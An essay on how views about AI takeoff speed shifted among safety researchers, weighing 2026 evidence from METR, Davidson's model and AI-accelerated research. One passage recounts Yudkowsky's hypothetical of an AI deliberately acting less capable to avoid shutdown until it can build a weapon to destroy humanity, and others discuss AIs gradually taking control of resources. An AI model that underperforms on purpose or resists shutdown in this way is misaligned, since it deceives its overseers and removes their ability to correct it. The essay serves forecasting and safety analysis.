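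A commenter who summarised Adamczewski was not satisfied with the obvious objection that people would fix the problem early, while the systems were still weak. An AI with slightly wrong goals might be hard to repair and still useful enough for its owners to keep. The commenter expected people to cope in the end, but mostly out of a general faith in humanity, because nobody had explained in detail how they would. Adamczewski similarly complained that the newer arguments had been developed much less carefully than Bostrom's. These included arguments about alignment without a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and separate worries such as AI causing a war between great powers or helping people who want to misuse it.

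Hanson replied to Christiano in April 2019 on Overcoming Bias. He saw the two stories as cases of the principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as a shareholder, hires an agent, such as a manager, who knows more and has different interests. Economists have studied this problem for decades and find that agents often take something extra for themselves, but Hanson knew of no finding that the losses become extreme as agents get smarter. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to run the kingdom. It is far from obvious that a more capable minister would leave the child worse off, and Hanson suspected the child would be better off.

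Christiano answered that his argument didn't require agents to behave worse than they do now. When a human manager takes more than a fair share, the money still belongs to a human. If AIs do most of the work, humans lose control of whatever the AIs keep for themselves, and the AIs can use it to gain more.

Hanson and Christiano could both be right, because Hanson's example of the young monarch is about whether the child ends up better off, while Christiano was asking who ends up in control. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that AI agents manage everything and each year divert 1% of the resources people still control. Every owner might be delighted with the service, particularly if the economy were growing at 19% a year. After 69 years people would control half of the world's resources, and after 230 years about a tenth, but at both points they would be enormously richer than they are today.

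Economists' findings may not settle even Hanson's half of this, because they are about agents who are subject to checks. Human ministers face courts, rivals and other people who can understand what they are doing, and a king can usually replace a minister with one who is no cleverer. Hanson expected similar checks to work on AI, while Christiano's stories are largely about how they might stop working. Neither could point to a case in which all the agents were much more capable than everyone who was supposed to supervise them.

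## Did researchers change their minds, or did new people arrive?

The average opinion in a field can change a lot without anyone changing their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 people work on AI risk and on average give a sudden takeoff a 60% chance. If 120 people then join who give it 20%, the average falls to 30%. Halving the average in this way requires the field to quadruple in size. If only 40 people had joined, the average would have fallen to 40%.

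Hanson's original readers may have kept their views while newer people started with different ones. The spread of gradual views around 2018 therefore doesn't prove that Christiano persuaded people whom Hanson had failed to persuade.

### Two memories of the same years

In 2020, after his 80,000 Hours interview came out, Garfinkel answered readers' questions online. One reader asked whether people in effective altruism had deferred to each other too much about AI risk, or whether nobody had examined the arguments properly. Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier, effective altruists who focus on the long-term future had seemed to think that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem, that human-level AI would probably come soon and suddenly, and that every existing criticism of the classic arguments was weak.

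Garfinkel was fairly confident that average views had shifted in the three years before 2020. He thought people had become less inclined to expect a jump in progress or a very early arrival of advanced AI, and worried about a wider range of dangers. But he warned that he might be exaggerating, and he was "a bit fuzzy" about his own earlier views.

He didn't think new evidence could be the whole explanation, because people could have made many of the same arguments years earlier. He concluded that the community must have made a mistake, either by taking too long to reach the new views or, more recently, by adopting them at all. This is a good argument if the same people held both sets of views. But if the average fell because newcomers disagreed with the people already there, it shows only that one group or the other was mistaken, as in any lasting disagreement.

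Max Daniel, who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that most of this didn't match his experience. He had started talking to researchers about AI risk in mid-2016, and as far as he could remember, the main positions of 2020 were already recognisable then. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had one view, and Christiano was writing about how to align AI built with existing methods. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about accidents in machine-learning systems by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford, had just been published. No view seemed especially dominant to Daniel.

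One researcher remembered hearing in the summer of 2017 that something else had replaced the Bostrom and Yudkowsky picture. He heard some of this at a meeting of effective altruism leaders. At an AI strategy event the following winter, he didn't notice many people expecting a sudden takeoff.

Daniel thought opinion had shifted mainly because younger people had arrived. They tended to know machine learning and to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI, and a few had become prominent. He thought most people who had a considered opinion in 2017, including himself, still held roughly the same one three years later. One influential safety researcher had told him in 2017 that human-level AI was extremely close, and in 2018 that it was even closer.

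The two men even disagreed about what people had said. Garfinkel remembered people seriously asking whether to encourage anyone to start a PhD in machine learning, since human-level AI might arrive before they finished. Daniel remembered only a joke by Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who dodged a question about dates at a 2016 event in Oxford by saying there would be time to finish a PhD.

Their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Daniel allowed that views might have changed among people he rarely met, or more than three years earlier. If much of the shift was over by the summer of 2017, he would have arrived partway through it. He was also describing people who had thought about their opinions, while Garfinkel was describing the average member of a movement. Members who had accepted the idea of a fast takeoff on trust would have been the quickest to drop it once prominent people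 began to talk differently, and Daniel may not have been thinking of them.

### Why the newcomers disagreed with MIRI

Shah said his experience was closer to Garfinkel's, and he corrected part of Daniel's explanation. Daniel had named Shah, Garfinkel and Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, as examples of the new generation, but none of them had started in machine learning. Shah had studied programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, and Garfinkel was in international relations. Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science.

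Shah suspected that he and the others had moved into machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI's approach. He had sometimes heard people say that the two sides disagree because those who start out liking mathematics join MIRI and those who start out liking machine learning join OpenAI or DeepMind, but he thought this was false. Daniel accepted the correction and added that he had trained in pure mathematics yet had long doubted the value of MIRI's mathematical research.

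After the correction, the arrival of new people explains less. If their training had determined their views, the growth of machine learning would explain both why they came and what they thought. But if they held their views before that training, it is still unclear why people who entered the field in about 2016 disagreed with its founders when most earlier entrants hadn't. Shah also doesn't say in his comment when these people formed their views on takeoff.

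Garfinkel fits both descriptions. Daniel counted him among the new people, but he had entered the field finding Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments quite convincing and then changed his mind. By 2020 he put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's future) at 0.1–1% over the next century. A reader recalled him saying in the interview that his estimate had fallen by an order of magnitude. Because a newcomer can adopt the standard view and drop it within a few years, counts of newcomers and converts would partly overlap.

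### Signs of change before 2018

Documents from the time, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show several changes of mind before Christiano's essay. The best documented is that of Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), he explained how he had gone from doubting the case for work on AI risk to supporting it.

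He first heard the case in 2007. Few people with relevant expertise endorsed it, so he assumed the experts had good objections they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he guessed that the objection might be the difference between "tools", which give people information, and "agents", which act on their own. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI, he got the impression that their colleagues were largely uninterested in MIRI's concerns, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. They didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

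In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, his longer account, published by Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky wrote that the reception of *Superintelligence* changed his mind most. When he skimmed the book before its release, he thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, Stuart Russell, who wrote the leading textbook on AI, agreed that there was a problem, and Karnofsky found the critics' objections weak. None of the AI researchers he saw respond used his argument about tools and agents. By early 2015, after reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he thought the risk was real.

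In 2015 Karnofsky accepted a case for worrying about AI that he had rejected in 2012, though he didn't say he had come to expect a gradual takeoff. By his own account, the content of the case had hardly changed. But he had since learned how experts responded when someone presented it in a form they took seriously. Hanson's arguments for a gradual takeoff could have succeeded in the same way if someone had restated them.

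Open Philanthropy also began to describe the problem in terms that didn't require a jump. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Hanson had used both revolutions in his growth series. Either a sudden or a gradual takeoff could meet this definition, so from May 2016, someone who expected gradual progress could agree with a major funder about what they were preparing for.

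Open disagreement with MIRI came next. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions an earlier post on why its researchers and Christiano, by then at OpenAI, were pursuing different research. It also reports that MIRI's director had sat on a safety panel with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and academia. That summer Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his reservations about MIRI's attempt to find a complete mathematical description of how an AI should reason. He gave this work about a 10% chance of being very helpful. He had more hope for training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano.

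Dewey's reservations were about research methods. He agreed with MIRI that some advanced AI systems would reach a point after which people could no longer intervene. So his post is good evidence that MIRI no longer set the field's opinions by mid-2017, but weak evidence that views on takeoff had changed. Still, seeing a funder openly disagree with MIRI about its research might have made it easier for people to disagree with MIRI about other things, including takeoff.

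In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019), the researcher Richard Ngo described a conference that January where people's reasons for working on AI safety varied far more than he had expected. He had previously thought of these reasons as parts of one idea, but he now counted at least six serious arguments, each of which a person could believe without the others.

The range of worries could have widened without anyone changing their mind. A reader of Adamczewski's essay on the shift in arguments pointed out that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main danger was bad people using AI. Perhaps the field had just begun to count them as members. Daniel similarly suggested that Christiano may have started explaining in public what he had thought all along. The reader of Adamczewski's essay also noted that newer worries could depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities.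 Countries race to build AI first partly because they expect such a jump to put the winner ahead.

### The optimists of 2019

In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Paul Christiano, Robin Hanson, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah, who were all fairly optimistic that developers would make AI safe without much extra effort from the people already worried about it. Shah summarised the interviews in his newsletter, writing that all four thought a discontinuity relatively unlikely and were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk.

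Shah's estimates imply that he thought a discontinuous takeoff was unlikely. He gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra work, which leaves a risk of about 10%. He put the chance of catastrophe at 70% if a discontinuous takeoff happened, though he was very unsure of this figure. The risk from discontinuous takeoffs can't exceed the total risk, so his probability of such a takeoff could be at most 10% divided by 70%, or about 14%.

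Gleave gave a reason that Hanson couldn't have given in 2008. AI seemed to him to be advancing through greater computing power rather than fundamental insights, which made it less likely that one discovery would put a project far ahead. For him at least, deep learning was part of the case for gradual progress, even though Yudkowsky had seen AlphaGo as evidence against it.

These interviews are poor evidence of average opinion, because AI Impacts chose people for their optimism, and expecting gradual progress is one of the main reasons to be optimistic. They are slightly better evidence of how the gradual view spread. Hanson had held it for more than a decade, and Christiano's 2014 essay on machine intelligence already did not rely on a sudden jump. Shah and Gleave had come to AI safety from other parts of computer science. In Shah's summary, none of the four describes giving up a belief in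 a sudden takeoff.

The best-known believers in a sudden takeoff didn't change their minds either. Yudkowsky still expected one in his 2021 debate with Christiano. Byrnes thought in 2019 that a takeoff over weeks or months was reasonably likely, and he defended a similar view in *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025.

| Person | Earlier position on takeoff | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Gradual and shared (2008) | The same (2019) |
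| Yudkowsky | Sudden and local (2008) | Sudden (2021) |
| Christiano | A case for concern without a jump (2014) | Probably slow (2018) |
| Byrnes | Weeks or months reasonably likely (2019) | Much the same (2025) |
| Garfinkel | Found the classic arguments quite convincing | No reason to expect a huge jump (about 2019) |

Only Garfinkel clearly changed sides, which supports Daniel's account, at least for prominent people. But people who have argued for a position in public for years are probably the least likely to abandon it. Less prominent people may have changed their minds more, such as the podcast listener whose estimated probability of a takeoff in under six months fell from about 50% to 5–20%.

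Byrnes also writes that the vast majority of safety researchers now reject his scenario and ask each other, "lol, can you believe that some people used to believe that?" People who say this are laughing at a belief they think others held, as researchers might after a change of generation. But Byrnes is only one frustrated opponent, and he may be caricaturing them.

### Did it matter that the advocates were insiders?

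Christiano and Grace both worked on AI safety and thought it urgent, whereas Hanson told most people to wait. The field may have accepted gradual views from its own members after rejecting them from a critic. If so, earlier arguments from insiders should have been better received than Hanson's.

Several such arguments existed. Garfinkel said Grace had made a good critique more than ten years before 2020. Members of her 2014 reading group objected to Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff. Daniel said some of Tomasik's posts predated the shift, and listed them with Bostrom's book and the 2008 debate among the key writing on takeoff speeds. Christiano had already done research with MIRI when he wrote his 2014 essay.

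None of this seems to have had much effect on the field at the time. When Grace wrote her 2018 essay, she was disappointed that years of debate, including her own contributions, had changed so few minds. Insider standing was therefore not enough to persuade people. It may have been necessary, or may have counted for more once Christiano had a job at OpenAI and a research programme that other people were joining.

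If Daniel is right about the summer of 2017, the 2018 essays also came too late to start the change, though they could have contributed to it. Garfinkel thought Christiano's essay had been "pretty influential in shifting views". Grace said in the AXRP interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021) that people had told her AI Impacts' list of arguments for fast progress, with replies, was particularly useful to them. But readers who already doubted a sudden takeoff could have found the list useful because it put their reasons in one place, not because it changed their minds. Christiano may also have influenced people before the essay, through his earlier writing and conversations that left no public record.

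By the end of 2019, some insiders were willing to accept the gradual view from Hanson himself. Shah agreed with almost everything in Hanson's interview, even though, as he noted, Hanson was more or less arguing that Shah shouldn't be doing his job. His main objection was to Hanson's claim that clever agents cause only limited losses to the people they work for. Byrnes read the same interview and disagreed with almost all of it. Both men cared about AI safety and knew who was speaking, so Hanson's standing can't explain the difference. It probably came from what each already believed about how intelligence works.

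### Evidence that would separate the causes

The dates alone can't show whether researchers changed their minds or new people arrived, because too much changed at once. *Superintelligence* made AI risk a respectable subject in 2014. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on it in 2015, and Open Philanthropy made AI risk a major priority in 2016. OpenAI and a new centre at Berkeley gave safety researchers somewhere to work besides MIRI and Oxford. Christiano and others offered them research that made sense without a sudden takeoff. AI was also improving quickly, and the gradual view was no longer tied to brain emulation or to Hanson's advice to wait.

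The number of people who joined is especially important. Garfinkel described AI safety and governance as "incredibly neglected" in 2017, and in a field that small, a few dozen newcomers could have shifted the average. In the example with 40 researchers, newcomers would have needed to outnumber existing members three to one to halve the average, unless some existing members also changed their minds.

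The explanations do predict different things about individuals.

| If the main cause was | Dated records should show |
|---|---|
| New evidence from deep learning | Old and new members moving together after particular results, and AI researchers outside the field moving too |
| Better arguments | Estimates falling soon after people read the new essays |
| Insider advocates | The same argument persuading more people when it comes from Christiano than from Hanson |
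| New arrivals | Each person's estimate staying about level, with later entrants starting lower |
| Less deference to MIRI | The largest changes among people who had never worked out a view of their own |

Some of this evidence already exists in polls from 2012–2013 and 2016. AI researchers gave about the same chance of a very fast takeoff in both, which suggests that neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo changed their views much overall. But they had thought such a takeoff unlikely from the start, so their estimates had less room to fall.

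Alexander's 2016 experiment gave readers different essays at random. A similar experiment could test whether insiders are more persuasive by giving everyone the same case for gradual progress and varying only the name on it. Readers in 2026 would be a poor substitute for those of 2008, though, since most would have heard of the debate and many would know how AI has developed since.

To test the other explanations, a survey could ask safety researchers when they joined the field, what they expected then and what they expect now. The answers would rely on memory, and Garfinkel was unsure of his own views from only a few years before. Emails and private drafts from 2014 to 2018 would be better evidence. Much of the debate took place in shared documents that outsiders never saw, and one reader of Adamczewski's essay suspected that the essay began as one.

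## How much of the gradual view is accepted in 2026, and does the evidence support it?

In 2026, the gradual view can mean that AI will improve without large jumps, that the takeoff will last years rather than months, or that competition and trade will keep any one project from getting far ahead. Many forecasters now reason from fairly smooth trends, and AI has mostly followed such trends so far. But the trends have steepened, and some of these forecasters now expect the last stage of the takeoff to take only months. The leading companies have stayed close to one another, but there is little sign that this is because they traded AI components, as Hanson expected them to.

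### The 2021 debate and Davidson's model

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which covers the two men's debate in late 2021, gives a reason why smooth progress might not look smooth. Suppose an AI's IQ has reached 200 and doubles every six months, and the AI thinks it needs 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they see how capable it is, its best plan is to act less capable for a year, so AI progress would appear to slow just before the disaster.

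Yudkowsky also argued that the Wright brothers built the first aeroplane that could fly, rather than enlarging one that had failed to. He expected the first world-transforming AI to come from a similar discovery, not from a GPT-3 with more parameters. The strongest models of 2026 still begin with pretraining, the kind of training that produced GPT-3. Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. That was an important addition, but several companies have made it.

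In January 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy gave Christiano's side a detailed numerical model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He ranked AI systems by "effective compute", the amount of calculation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He then estimated how much more effective compute it would take to train an AI able to do every human job than one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His estimates ranged from ten times as much to a billion times, with around 10,000 times the most likely. According to the review in Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to go from 20% of jobs to all of them in about three years, partly because AI would help with the research.

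Davidson expected the next stage, from AI that matches human professionals to AI far beyond them, to be much faster, taking between one and twelve months. One of his rough calculations shows why. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doubling is a hundred times harder by the time AI reaches human level, it takes 4 million researcher-years. A company that could train such an AI would have enough computers to run about 100 million copies of it. If each did the work of one researcher, the doubling would take about two weeks, though Davidson put it at roughly a month.

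Those copies might not all have useful work to do, since AI research also needs computers for experiments. Davidson accounted for this with a formula economists use to describe how easily one input can replace another. In a simple version with equal weights, research output is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where L is labour, K is everything else, and both start at 1. If ρ is 0, this becomes √(KL), and adding labour can raise output without limit. Davidson used −0.5, which makes a shortage of computers much more serious, because if K stays fixed, even unlimited labour raises output only fourfold.

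The model still usually produced an explosion, mainly through better software, though hardware also got a large boost. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer found it hard to prevent one by changing the settings, although the model's own "conservative" settings did. Davidson acknowledged that he had mostly assumed away MIRI's main worry, that somebody might invent a new kind of AI for which the old relation between compute and ability doesn't hold.

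By 2023, the best-developed gradual model had a final stage lasting less than a year. Its dates now look late. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's potential around 2034, but the reviewer wondered in 2023 whether they already had.

### Has AI progress jumped?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI models can complete about half the time, measured by how long a person would take. METR first estimated that this "time horizon" doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes an update in which the horizon doubled about every three and a half months among recent models, or grew about tenfold a year.

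The change was not a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025. In August of that year, he wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, similarly found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One of its four measures, based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

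If AI progresses at twice its old rate for a year, it is then one year ahead of its previous trend. But AI Impacts was looking for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the old rate.

A larger change appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. The figures give each model's loss, measured after pretraining, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right next piece of code grew by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it.

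Nine months at the new rate lowers the loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. By AI Impacts' method, that puts OpenAI about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend, a lead similar to AlexNet's in 2012. If the new rate continued, OpenAI would be ten years ahead around October 2027 without any single model making a large jump.

The old rate may be a poor baseline, though. A LessWrong member argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the rate of 0.022 reflects a period when OpenAI's progress had stalled, and much of the sevenfold acceleration was OpenAI catching up. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4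 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of code was small.

The main reason not to read too much into the loss is that OpenAI's models improved a great deal during those flat years. Lorica gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, an early reasoning model, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). The two had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

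The reverse happened in 2026, when the loss fell sharply but two broad capability indices stayed on trend. METR hypothesized in a December note that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone confirms an explanation, people who expect jumps can cite the loss and gradualists can cite the indices.

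Yudkowsky objected to OpenAI's graph for a different reason, writing that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. He had made much the same objection to smooth trend lines in 2021. It still seems right, because people can't use a good forecast of the loss to predict when a model will be able to break into a bank.

A result from December 2026 shows why this matters in practice. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs simulated company networks for AI models to attack. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reports that these two OpenAI models took over its hardest network in every completed run, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The test had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. But going from never to always within one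 generation is a jump in what an attacker can do, even if each step of the attack became only moderately more reliable.

An easier version did come first, as Christiano would expect. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network. Anyone watching these tests had some warning, but only months of it.

The claim that AI would improve without large jumps has held up well on broad measures and less well on particular abilities. None of the advances described here resembles the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of years ahead of the trend in explosives. The claim also seems to be the most widely accepted part of the gradual view. In 2025 Byrnes complained that the vast majority of safety researchers found the older picture of a sudden takeoff laughable, and the forecasts that researchers argued about in late 2026 mostly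 extend or bend a trend line.

### Years or months?

Yudkowsky's original reason for expecting a fast takeoff was that AI would improve AI. In 2022 nobody could point to a test of this. Since then METR has spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

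METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

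Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. AI progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more compute. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter about equally (ρ = 0), so the labour required rises with the square of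 the speed-up. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a speed-up of two to three times, which requires four to nine times the labour.

Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. She compares this to a company whose researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

These numbers depend heavily on the bottleneck. With Davidson's value of −0.5 in the simple formula above, the same speed-ups need far more labour.

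| Speed-up in research on algorithms | Labour needed if ρ = 0 | Labour needed if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 2.5 times | 6 times | 14 times |
| 3 times | 9 times | 42 times |
| 4 times | 16 times | No amount is enough |

If Davidson's value is right, Anthropic may already be near the limit of what extra thinking can do without more computers. If the limit is much further away, progress could keep accelerating. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent this, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement). But seeing no bottleneck at twice the normal speed is only modest evidence about what would happen at ten times the normal speed.

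Reinforcement learning is a serious rival explanation for the doubling. In a recent comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. The leading edge of the field is also not moving at four times its original speed, as it should be if AI had caused a second acceleration on top of the first.

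METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025. It disagrees about why the faster pace has lasted, but its reasons are redacted. Another LessWrong member redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. In that case, there would be less acceleration to attribute to AI.

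The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both accounts can be true if AI replaced effort the company would otherwise have needed from elsewhere, but Kavukcuoglu's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

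Whether such a loop explodes depends on what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort that goes into it. It plays much the same role as the reactor's k in Yudkowsky's 2013 report. If r is above 1, AI researchers can keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of computers. If it is below 1, improvements become harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and progress slows.

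Davidson (2026) considers why people may overestimate r in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so part of their apparent benefit comes from extra compute that would not be available during a software intelligence explosion. In his invented example, a company's new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when the company tests them at this year's larger scale, but they are only 2.5 times as efficient at last year's scale.

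Davidson thinks the effect on r is small. Yet in his example the growth rate falls by about a quarter, from ln 3.3 to ln 2.5, which would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. A modest correction like this could decide the question if the true value of r is near 1. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed to settle it.

Forecasters have not waited for that. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report, though its members already expected rapid progress. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier,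 the chance of this happening by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will follow before 2028, which would put less than a year between the two stages.

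These dates are uncertain, partly because the METR report influenced them more than any other source did, and that report leaves the cause of the acceleration uncertain. The model was very wrong in August and might be wrong again in November, and its makers say they could not reach strong conclusions about where it had failed. Other gradualists, such as Erdil, still expect slower progress.

The answer also depends on when the takeoff starts. If it started when AI became useful enough to attract enormous investment, it has already lasted years. AI companies' sales support Christiano's view that weaker systems would earn a lot of money first. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this acceleration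 came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

Christiano's own test for a slow takeoff is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This test is much harder to pass on a short timeline. If a one-year doubling began in January 2029, and output grew by 3% in both 2025 and 2026, output would have to grow by about 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 for the four-year doubling to come first. AI could therefore progress smoothly and still produce what Christiano called a fast takeoff.

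### How close are the rivals?

At first sight, the evidence strongly supports Hanson's most important claim, that secrets would leak quickly enough to stop one project from leaving the rest behind. On 24 October 2026, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55 on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Moonshot's model. Moonshot also promised to release the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it.

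Four days later, Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, nine points above Argon and so about seven above Moonshot's model. In November it ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first. No company has held the lead for long, and a model whose weights anyone can download may be only months behind the best models that companies sell.

The leaders' advantage is probably larger than it appears in public rankings. At first only selected users could try Gemini 4 Carbon, and OpenAI's loss figures include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's staff also report a twelvefold speed-up from using internal models. A takeoff depends on the best system a company can use for its own research, and outsiders can't rank those systems.

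Companies have also become careful about what they reveal. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Kaplan writes that laboratories rarely share data on their loss. This secrecy is a little like that of UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company that privately used its tools to improve those same tools. A venture capitalist in 2026 would take UberTool's plan seriously. But Hanson did not imagine several such companies competing, all selling their tools to the public to fund the work.

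Secrecy hasn't kept the largest recent innovation within one company. If nostalgebraist is right about reinforcement learning, Anthropic needed about a year to get the benefit that OpenAI had got in 2024, and then overtook OpenAI. OpenAI led the field during that year but didn't come close to dominating the world. Still, a year is a long delay. With a time horizon that doubles every three and a half months, a company that is a year behind can automate tasks only about a tenth as long as the leader can.

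Hanson expected companies to catch up largely through trade, but the evidence for this is weaker. They seem to catch up mostly by developing similar methods themselves. His related claim that content matters more than architecture has some new support, though. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the best public training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, while better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, better text accounted for about two thirds of the total gain.

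Because Patel and Han used only public material, their result also gives some idea of how much progress reached everyone. It doesn't vindicate Cyc's approach, since people collected and filtered the text with software. Their training runs were tiny by commercial standards, and the balance could differ in large ones.

The leading AI companies are close together in 2026, but that may not last if AI research starts to speed itself up. If one company doubled its rate of progress while its rivals kept to the old rate, it would gain on them each year by what used to be a year's progress. METR's figure for Anthropic is 1.9, compared with 1.4 for all developers. The difference could be an early sign of this, or it could mean only that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, as METR suggests.

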